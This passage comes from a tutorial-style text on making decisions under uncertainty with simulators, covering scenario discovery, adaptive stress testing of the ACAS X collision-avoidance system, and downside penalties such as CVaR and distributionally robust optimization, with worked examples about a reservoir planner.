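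A plateau of high scores is weaker evidence than a single spike. Rules with similar settings release similar amounts of water, so the same lucky weather raises all their scores. The planner could test each version on new weather, but then she might as well rerun the original rule on new weather. An investment firm can't generate a new price history, and trading rules that wait 50 and 51 days before selling will profit from the same lucky month.

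Simulator error can also produce a plateau. The straight line fitted to the tent-shaped graph predicts 97.5, 98.5 and 99.5 for t = 0.98, 0.99 and 1, but the real results are 99, 100 and 0. An analyst who checked the neighbouring settings in the simulator would find nothing wrong.

A stress test can also change the simulator's assumptions. For example, halving the length of its time steps should make little difference to a sound strategy's performance, so a large drop suggests that the strategy exploits calculation errors.

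Changing an assumption can also reverse a decision. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a case from RAND, an American research organisation. After the attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress agreed to compensate insurers for very large losses if they offered the cover again. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, two government agencies estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that without the law, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack. RAND varied this assumption along with 16 others and found that the law would save taxpayers money at almost any other level of payment, and Congress renewed it.

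### Scenario discovery

Some failures occur only when several conditions change together, so changing one at a time misses them. *Robust decision making*, a planning method that Lempert and others developed at RAND, looks for such combinations. It is meant for cases in which the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the likelihood of future events. An analysis has four steps, which the planners repeat until they settle on a strategy:

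1. Agree on goals, the options and the uncertain conditions.
2. Run a proposed strategy in hundreds or thousands of combinations of those conditions.
3. Search the results for a few conditions that together separate the failures from the successes. This step is called *scenario discovery*.
4. Revise the strategy to cope with those conditions, and weigh the benefit against the cost.

RAND applied the method to a water plan in southern California. In 2005, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency planned to use 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, but it did not consider climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases running to 2030. It counted a case as a failure if the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20 percent more than in the agency's best estimate.

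The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Three of the six uncertain conditions mattered, but only when they occurred together: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less of that water reaching the aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than expected. The agency could then plan for this combination instead of 120 separate failures.

RAND next simulated a version of the plan in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and water storage for dry years. This version failed in 25 cases. Other additions would have prevented almost all the failures but been harder to carry out.

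Failures fell from 120 of the 200 cases to 25, or from 60 percent to 12.5 percent, but these percentages are not probabilities of failure. The cases represent different assumptions, and the method doesn't require anyone to say how likely each one is. If dry futures are less likely than their share of the cases, the real risk was lower than these percentages for both plans. The comparison between the plans is more reliable because both faced the same cases. Selection bias is probably small, since RAND compared only seven plans and the difference is large.

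#### How the search can mislead

The *patient rule induction method* (PRIM) is a widely used algorithm for scenario discovery. It starts with a box containing every run, with one dimension for each uncertain condition. It then repeatedly trims a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures in the box. The final box can be described simply, for example as "at least 10 percent less rain and at least 3 percent less reaching the aquifers".

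But PRIM tries many boxes and keeps the best, so the optimizer's curse applies to the box as well. Suppose 60 percent of runs fail for reasons unrelated to the listed conditions, and an analyst compares 100 separate boxes with 20 runs in each. On average, the box with the most failures will have a failure rate of about 86 percent. The analyst can check for this by running new cases inside the box.

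The danger is greatest when runs are scarce. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) warns that sparse sampling can limit the statistical significance of the scenarios. In *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, Arzamasov (2019) trains a statistical model on the available runs, uses it to predict the outcomes of many more, and gives those predictions to PRIM. In his experiments, this cut the required simulator runs by 75 percent on average. But the predictions add no new evidence about the strategy, so new simulator runs remain the better check on a box.

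### Adaptive stress testing

Scenario discovery works best with a few conditions that stay fixed during a run. A collision between two aircraft can depend on what each pilot does in every second of an encounter, so there are far too many combinations to test. *Adaptive stress testing* searches them for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of other aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. It was under development to replace an older system called TCAS. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search works as follows:

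1. Draw a starting situation, with positions, speeds and headings for the aircraft.
2. At each time step, choose the random events. In this study, these were the pilots' own manoeuvres when they were not following an instruction.
3. Add the logarithm of each event's probability density to the path's score. The sum is highest for the likeliest sequence of events.
4. At the end, add a bonus if the path led to a failure. Otherwise, subtract the closest distance between the aircraft, so that near misses score better than wide ones.
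5. Start again from the same situation, mostly repeating choices that have led to high scores but also trying new ones. After a set number of attempts, report the path with the highest score.

The search program picks the *seeds*, the numbers from which the simulator generates its random events, and can replay any path by reusing the same seeds. It doesn't need access to the internals of the collision-avoidance software.

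The search found a failure from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft situations with the same computing time.

The 18 percent is the share of starting situations from which the program found at least one path to a failure, however unlikely that path was. This stress-test result would be badly misleading as an average. In nearly six million randomly drawn encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a failure rate of about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly a thousandth of 18 percent. The software versions differ, but the gap exists mainly because the two figures measure different things.

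Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, the search returned 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. Random simulation also showed ACAS X to be safer overall, but it would have needed far more runs to find the rare encounters in which ACAS X did worse. In some of these, ACAS X warned the pilots later than TCAS did. Later warnings help avoid unnecessary alerts but leave less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

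### Failures that are not worth preventing

Some of the failures in the aircraft study required a pilot to fly level and then suddenly accelerate towards another aircraft just before passing it. Lee and colleagues consider such manoeuvres extremely unlikely, and less likely than their model implies. ACAS X could guard against them by intervening earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts in ordinary flights.

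They also found a failure with a different cause, a fault in how the aircraft coordinated. When three aircraft met, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three would then get the same instruction and come closer without separating in height. The ACAS X developers already knew of this fault, and the teams for both systems were working on it. This failure was also very rare, but correcting a coordination fault need not mean more alerts in ordinary flights.

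Double storms reduce the average for the planner's rule from 125 to 123. Keeping the reservoir lower would prevent the floods but take 3 points off its score every year, for an average of 122. On average performance alone, she should accept the occasional flood.

Her decision depends on how often double storms occur. If the true rate is one in 50 years, the original rule averages only 121, and the safer rule is better. A century of river records is too short to settle this, because even at that rate there is a 40 percent chance that 100 years contain at most one double storm. Since rare failures are so hard to weigh, the planner should work out how frequent a failure would have to be to justify guarding against it. Here the safer rule is better if double storms occur more often than about one year in 67.

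The most likely path to failure does not always reveal the most important fault to fix. Suppose one fault causes failure on a single path with a probability of one in a million, and another causes failure on 100,000 different paths, each with a probability of one in 100 million. A search for the most likely path will report the first fault, although the second is a thousand times more likely to cause a failure.

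### Ranking robots by an estimated worst case

Engineers often use stress tests to choose between strategies as well as to find their weaknesses, on the theory that a robot that withstands harsh treatment in simulation will also do well in reality. Khor and Weng tested this by training an "attacker" for each of their 13 humanoid-robot policies to push on the simulated robot's joints and limbs. The resulting ranking predicted real performance slightly less accurately than the ordinary simulation, which was also a poor guide.

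The pessimistic adjustment that reached a rank correlation of 0.55 requires no new trial. It reweights the states the robot passed through in the ordinary simulation to make their average reward as low as possible. A limit, k, on how far the weights can move keeps the adjustment from putting all the weight on the worst state.

Khor and Weng then tested five walking policies on foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulator had no such objects, so it applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the ankles and feet instead. When they scored the policies on stability, the simulated ranking had a correlation of −0.3 with the real one, both with and without these forces. The worst-case adjustment raised this to 0.3 without the forces and to as much as 0.9 with them. When they used the original reward, the simulation with forces ranked all five policies correctly without the adjustment.

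This is promising but weak evidence. With five policies, a random ranking has a correlation of 0.3 or more about a third of the time, and 0.9 or more about 4 percent of the time. The best k may also vary between tasks, since the 0.55 came with k = 2.5, while Khor and Weng report the 0.9 for k = 6.

The proposed proof that the worst-case ranking is at least as reliable as the ordinary one for any k relies on the claim that the new weights always reduce the variance of the rewards. This is false for strategies with rare, large losses. If a strategy earns 100 points in 99 percent of states and loses 100 in the other 1 percent, raising the weight of the losses to 10 percent, which is well within the limit of k = 2.5, makes the variance about nine times as large.

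The experiments suggest why harsh simulated worlds can be poor predictors. The simulated forces made the robot's joints move erratically, through many positions they did not reach on the real obstacles. The robot's motion on those obstacles looked more like its motion in the undisturbed simulation. A stress test helps rank strategies only if its difficulties resemble those the strategies will face in reality.

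### Failures that nobody thought to simulate

A stress test can find only failures that the simulator can produce. The aircraft simulator had perfect sensors, and its pilots always obeyed instructions after a delay of three to five seconds, so no search could find collisions caused by a faulty altimeter or by a pilot who ignored the system. Lee and colleagues note that even within the simulator, a search that finds no failures doesn't prove there are none.

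Details missing from a simulator can also create false failures. The simulator left out ACAS X's early warnings about nearby traffic, which would make pilots less likely to turn suddenly towards another aircraft. A search for failures can find ones that occur only because of such gaps, just as a search for high scores can find strategies that score well only because of flaws in the simulator. Engineers should therefore check that a reported failure could happen in reality before changing the strategy to prevent it.

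The planner can partly protect herself by simulating effects without modelling their causes. Her simulator may not model floating trees, ice or power cuts, but she can jam a simulated gate for a week and see whether her rule still works. One such test covers every cause of a jammed gate, including those she has never thought of. This approach won't help with an effect she hasn't imagined, such as a false water-level reading that makes a full reservoir look half empty.

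### When a stress test becomes another target

Suppose the planner tests her 1,000 rules against a list of 20 severe floods and keeps only those that survive all of them. Fifty of the rules are sturdy and fail in 2 percent of severe floods, while the other 950 are fragile and fail in 20 percent. If the failures are independent, about 33 sturdy rules and 11 fragile ones will pass. The test therefore raises the share of sturdy rules among her candidates from 5 percent to 75 percent.

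But the list no longer measures how safe the remaining rules are. They all have a perfect record on it, yet on average they will fail in about 6 percent of other severe floods. To estimate that failure rate, she needs new floods of the same kind, which serve as holdout worlds for the stress test.

The list can lose all its value if the people who write the rules know what is on it and revise each rule until it passes. They might add an instruction to open the gates whenever the water follows the exact pattern of the ninth flood. If the revisions help only with the listed floods, all 1,000 rules pass, and one picked at random fails in 19 percent of new floods, the same as if she had never run the test. Most of these rules would fail in at least one of twenty new floods, since a fragile rule has only a 1 percent chance of surviving them all.

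Stress tests reduce selection bias most when they detect the flaws that a wide search tends to find. For example, the planner's detailed simulator double-counted water, and one rule in 1,000 exploited this flaw, which lowered the expected real performance of her pick from 1,000 candidates to −2.6. Suppose she discards any winner whose score collapses when she shortens the time steps and takes the next-highest-scoring rule instead. If this test catches 90 percent of the rules that exploit the flaw and rejects no others, the pick's expected real performance rises to about 0.8.

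This gain disappears if she responds by searching more widely. With 10,000 candidates, an average of ten rules exploit the flaw and one of them passes the test, so her expected performance falls back to −2.5. To search ten times as widely at the same risk, she would need a test that misses only 1 percent of these rules. An evolutionary search is even harder to guard against if passing the test is part of the score, because it also copies rules that exploit the flaw without the test detecting it.

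## Penalties on fragile downside

A strategy is *fragile* if it does well in most worlds and very badly in a few. The planner's rule from the stress tests is fragile because it earns 125 points in an ordinary year but loses 75 in the one year in 100 that has a double storm. It averages 123 points a year, while the safer rule that keeps the reservoir lower earns a steady 122.

A *downside penalty* lowers a strategy's score according to how badly it does in its worst worlds. Analysts use several kinds, and each can reverse the ranking of these two rules.

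### How the penalties work

The simplest penalty subtracts a multiple of the spread:

score(i) = mean(i) − λ × SD(i)

SD(i) is the standard deviation of strategy i's results across worlds, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. The fragile rule has a standard deviation of 19.9 points, so the safer rule ranks first if λ is above about 0.05. But the penalty also treats unusually good results as risk. A rule that earned 122 points in most years and 322 once a century would have the same standard deviation. With λ = 0.5, it would score 114 and rank below the safer rule, although it never earns less than the safer rule.

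*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of S(i, w), the result of strategy i in world w, over the worst fraction α of worlds. With α at 10 percent, double storms make up a tenth of the fragile rule's worst years, so its CVaR is 0.1 × (−75) + 0.9 × 125, or 105. With α at 100 percent, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

*Minimax regret* compares strategies within each world. A strategy's regret in a world is the best result that any candidate gets there minus its own result. The planner picks the strategy i with the smallest value of

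max over w of [ max over j of S(j, w) − S(i, w) ]

The fragile rule's largest regret is 197 points, in a double storm, and the safer rule's is 3, in an ordinary year. Regret excludes losses that no candidate could have avoided. If every rule earned nothing in an extreme drought, for example, this would lower every rule's CVaR but add no regret. However, minimax regret ignores how likely each world is, and adding a third candidate can reverse the ranking of the first two.

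*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) allows for doubt about how often each world occurs. The analyst defines an *ambiguity set* of plausible probability distributions Q and gives each strategy its lowest average over that set:

score(i) = min over Q of E_Q[S(i, w)]

If double storms might occur in up to 2 percent of years, the fragile rule scores 125 − 0.02 × 200, or 121. The safer rule is better if that upper limit is above 1.5 percent, the break-even rate from the stress test.

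| Measure | Fragile rule | Safer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 123 | 122 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 113 | 122 |
| CVaR, worst 10 percent | 105 | 122 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 197 | 3 |
| DRO, double storms in up to 2 percent of years | 121 | 122 |

CVaR is a special case of DRO in which any world could be up to 1/α times as common as expected. With α at 10 percent, double storms could occur in 10 percent of years. The result is again 125 − 0.1 × 200, or 105.

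### When the failure is missing from the sample

In another invented example, strategy A earns 10 points in 95 percent of worlds and loses 200 in the rest, so its true average is −0.5 points. Strategy B is clearly the better choice because it earns 5 points in every world.

But if the planner runs both strategies in ten randomly drawn worlds, there is a 60 percent chance that A never fails. A then scores 10 in every world, so its mean and its CVaR for any α are 10, and its standard deviation and largest regret are zero. A beats B on all of these measures. Increasing λ would change nothing, because the spread it multiplies is zero.

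If she adds an eleventh world that triggers the failure, A's mean falls to −9 and B wins on every measure. The failure then occurs in one in 11 worlds instead of the correct one in 20, but B also wins if she gives the extra world its correct weight of 5 percent.

The penalty made no difference here. There was no failure to penalise until the eleventh world was added, and then the plain mean was enough. A penalty makes a difference only when the worlds contain the failure and the average still favours the fragile strategy, as with the double storms.

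With random sampling, the planner would need 59 worlds for a 95 percent chance of seeing A fail at least once. A stress test can find the failure with far fewer runs if she has some idea where to look.

### Why a penalty can reduce the optimizer's curse

Penalties can also help with the optimizer's curse by discounting the candidates whose scores are least certain. Suppose the planner has 500 rules whose scores have a random error of 5 points and 500 whose scores have an error of 20. Real performance averages 100 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10. The top score nearly always comes from the group with the larger error. That score averages 168, but the real performance of the rule behind it averages only 114.

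If she deducts four times each score's *standard error* (the standard deviation of its random error), the winner nearly always comes from the precise group. The winner's score averages 134 before the deduction, and its real performance averages 127. The penalty reduces the overstatement from 54 points to 7 and raises the winner's real performance by about 14 points.

Deducting only one standard error would not have been enough, because the best noisy rule would still have led by 148 to 129. The penalized score is also a poor forecast, since the winner's 114 after the full deduction is well below its real performance. She should use the score only for ranking, and estimate the winner's performance by shrinkage or with a holdout.

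This penalty is on uncertainty about the score, which is different from risk across worlds. In the planner's original test, a rule's results varied by about 100 points from year to year. Simulating more years would make the average more precise but would not reduce this variation. A utility that can save in good years for bad ones may not mind the variation, but one that a single flood could bankrupt should, however precise the average is.

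The two penalties give the same ranking when every rule has the same number of independent simulated years, n, and λ is adjusted to match. The standard error is then the spread divided by √n, so a penalty on risk also discounts uncertain scores. If some rules have more simulated years than others, the planner has to choose whether to penalize risk or uncertainty.

### What the theorems guarantee

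Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, prove that a DRO score can serve as a safe lower limit on real performance. The *Wasserstein metric* is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of the sampled worlds.

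They choose ε so that the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β. When it does, every strategy's lowest average over the set is at most its true average. This bound holds for all the candidates at once, including the winner, so the planner doesn't need to know how many she tried.

The proof assumes that the worlds are drawn independently from the true distribution and that extreme conditions are roughly as rare as under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. The planner must also run all the candidates in the same worlds and be able to calculate their results in worlds she has not drawn. The guarantee does not cover simulator error.

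The guaranteed radius can also be very large. If each world has m uncertain quantities, with m above 2, the radius for n worlds eventually shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/m). With ten uncertain quantities, halving it takes 1,024 times as many worlds. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say the theoretical radius is too cautious in practice and recommend choosing a smaller one by resampling the data or by cross-validation. The proof does not cover a radius chosen that way.

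If costs are a convex function of conditions that can take any value, the worst-case cost is the average cost plus ε times the steepest rate at which the cost changes with the conditions. The method therefore penalizes strategies that are sensitive to small changes in conditions. If all the strategies are equally sensitive, the penalty raises their forecast costs by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

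#### The smallest sufficient penalty

Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, work out how large the deduction must be. They define disappointment as a real cost above the predicted one. If an analyst predicts the cost of a fixed strategy with the plain average, the chance of disappointment approaches 50 percent as the sample grows, although the typical disappointment shrinks. They require this chance to fall exponentially instead, roughly as e^(−rn) for n samples and a chosen rate r, and prove that a form of DRO makes the smallest deduction of any prediction method that meets this requirement.

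Its ambiguity set contains every distribution p that satisfies

sum over w of f(w) × log( f(w)/p(w) ) ≤ r

where f(w) is the observed frequency of world w. The left side is the *relative entropy*, another name for KL divergence. The proof assumes independent samples and a finite list of possible worlds that the analyst knows in advance. For small r, the deduction is proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the results, so the simple penalty on spread approximates the optimal one.

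This method can guard against a failure that the sample missed. Suppose A did not fail in any of ten sampled worlds, but the planner knows that it could fail and would then score −200. If the failure rate is q, the relative entropy is −log(1 − q). With r = 0.3, e^(−rn) is about 5 percent, and the set includes every failure rate up to 26 percent. A's score is 10 − 0.26 × 210, or about −44, so she chooses B.

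Van Parys and colleagues point out that most earlier work swapped the two distributions in the formula. The swapped version includes only distributions that give zero probability to any world not in the sample, so it would leave A's score at 10.

The 5 percent figure is only approximate. The bound for finite samples multiplies e^(−rn) by (n + 1)^d, where d is the number of possible worlds. With ten samples and two possible worlds, the multiplier is 121, so the bound guarantees nothing at this setting. The method does not need to draw the failure at random, but someone still has to put it on the list and work out what A would lose. A stress test can supply that information.

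### Training a robot on its worst worlds

*EPOpt*, one of the methods in the ball-balancer and cart-pole trials, used CVaR as its objective. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward. They varied the mass of its torso, the friction of the ground, and the damping and inertia of its joints. Each round of training had three steps:

1. Draw 240 simulators with random settings and run the current policy once in each.
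2. Keep only the runs with the lowest returns, such as the worst 10 percent.
3. Adjust the policy to do better on those runs.

Training on only the worst runs from the start was unstable. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that it discouraged the exploration needed to find good behaviour, so they trained on all the runs for the first 100 rounds and only the worst ones for the next 100. The table gives the returns from testing the policies over a grid of simulator settings. A return above about 2,500 roughly means the robot kept hopping without falling.

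| Runs used in training | Average return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average settings | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Varied simulators, all runs | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Varied simulators, worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Varied simulators, worst 10% | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Varied simulators, worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Varying the simulator accounted for all of the gain in average return. Adding the penalty then lowered the average by 5 percent but more than doubled the 10th percentile, so it greatly reduced the number of falls. It did less for the very worst runs, raising the 5th percentile only from 1,198 to 1,618.

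In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the torso mass fixed during training and varied only the other settings. The policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when they had varied the mass too. A penalty can therefore give some protection against a change that was absent from the training worlds, perhaps because a policy that copes with varied friction and damping can also tolerate a somewhat heavier torso. All of these tests were run in simulation, with the same physics engine as the training.

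### Penalizing uncertainty instead of risk

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) penalizes uncertainty about a strategy's measured gain, but not the strategy's risk across worlds. It uses data from a trial that randomly assigned about 680,000 patients of an American pharmacy to a control group or to one of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination.

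They trained a model on 474,667 of the patients. The model predicted a 20 percent increase in the vaccination rate if every patient got the message it rated best. They then checked this policy on the other 203,429 patients by inverse probability weighting, as in the refugee studies. The estimated increase was 3.5 percent and was not statistically significant.

Few patients counted in that estimate. With 23 options, only about 9,000 of the test patients happened to be in the group that the policy would have chosen for them. The new method therefore keeps some of the trial's randomness. It starts from the trial's own probabilities and shifts them towards the options that look better. With one message and a control group, the shift for each patient is proportional to

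predicted effect / variance of the estimated effect

until the probability reaches 0 or 1. The method makes large changes only where the predicted effect is large compared with the noise in measuring it.

One policy found with the penalty also had an estimated increase of about 3.5 percent, but it was significant at the 95 percent level. Another had half that increase and was significant at the 99 percent level. So the penalty made the gain easier to confirm but did not make it larger. The paper identifies both policies by their results on the test patients. If those results also helped to select the policies, the stated confidence is somewhat too high. The model's own predictions were still far too optimistic for the penalized policies.

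Bastani and colleagues also tried the method on simulated refugee placements. When no location suited any refugee better than another, none of its policies showed a significant gain, which was correct. When locations made a small difference, the ordinary method still found no significant gain, but the new method found gains significant at up to the 99 percent level.

### Tail averages are noisy

A CVaR score depends on few worlds, so it has a larger random error than the mean. If 100 simulated years contain zero, one or two double storms, the fragile rule's mean is 125, 123 or 121, but its CVaR over the worst 10 percent is 125, 105 or 85. The CVaR is ten times as noisy because each double storm lowers it by 20 and the mean by only 2.

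Selection makes this worse. If the planner tests 1,000 equally fragile rules, each on its own 100 years of weather, about 370 will be tested on weather with no double storm. The highest CVaR score is 125, which is 20 points too high, while the highest mean is only 2 points too high. An optimizer that maximizes CVaR can therefore overfit to a few bad worlds.

Noise may also explain why the smallest fraction in EPOpt, the worst 5 percent of runs, gave mixed results. Training on it used only 12 runs per round and gave a lower average and 10th percentile than training on the worst 10 percent.

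If the planner knew how often double storms occur, she could use importance sampling, as in the stress tests, to get a much less noisy estimate of the tail.

### How strong should the penalty be?

Any penalty on a fragile strategy can lower average performance. Choosing the safer rule lowers the utility's average by 1 point a year, and EPOpt lowered average return by 5 percent. Very strong penalties can make the data irrelevant. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, for natural choices of the ambiguity set, an investor who keeps increasing the set's radius ends up with equal amounts of every asset, whatever the past returns were.

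The planner can't use her selection scores to set the penalty's strength, because the unpenalized choice has the highest selection score by definition. Iyengar and colleagues illustrate this with a portfolio of 40 assets and 100 samples of their returns. The true cost was lowest at a moderate DRO radius. The plain average understated the cost, while five-fold cross-validation overstated it, as expected when each portfolio is fitted to only 80 of the samples. The Optimizer's Information Criterion followed the true cost closely enough to find the best radius.

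Inference-aware optimization sets the penalty's strength in advance. The analyst states the gain she hopes for, g, and the ratio of gain to standard error she wants, z. The method accepts a change to the policy only if each extra unit of expected gain adds no more than 2g/z² to the squared standard error. If the model's predictions are right and the policy achieves the gain g, the expected ratio is at least z. But the measured ratio varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1, so an expected ratio of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, gives only an even chance of reaching that threshold. For an 80 percent chance, she needs a z of 2.8.

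A fresh holdout can also help choose the strength of the penalty. None of these methods can detect a failure that is missing from the data. If A never failed in the ten sampled worlds, it beats B in every subset of them, so cross-validation would give the planner no reason to add a penalty.
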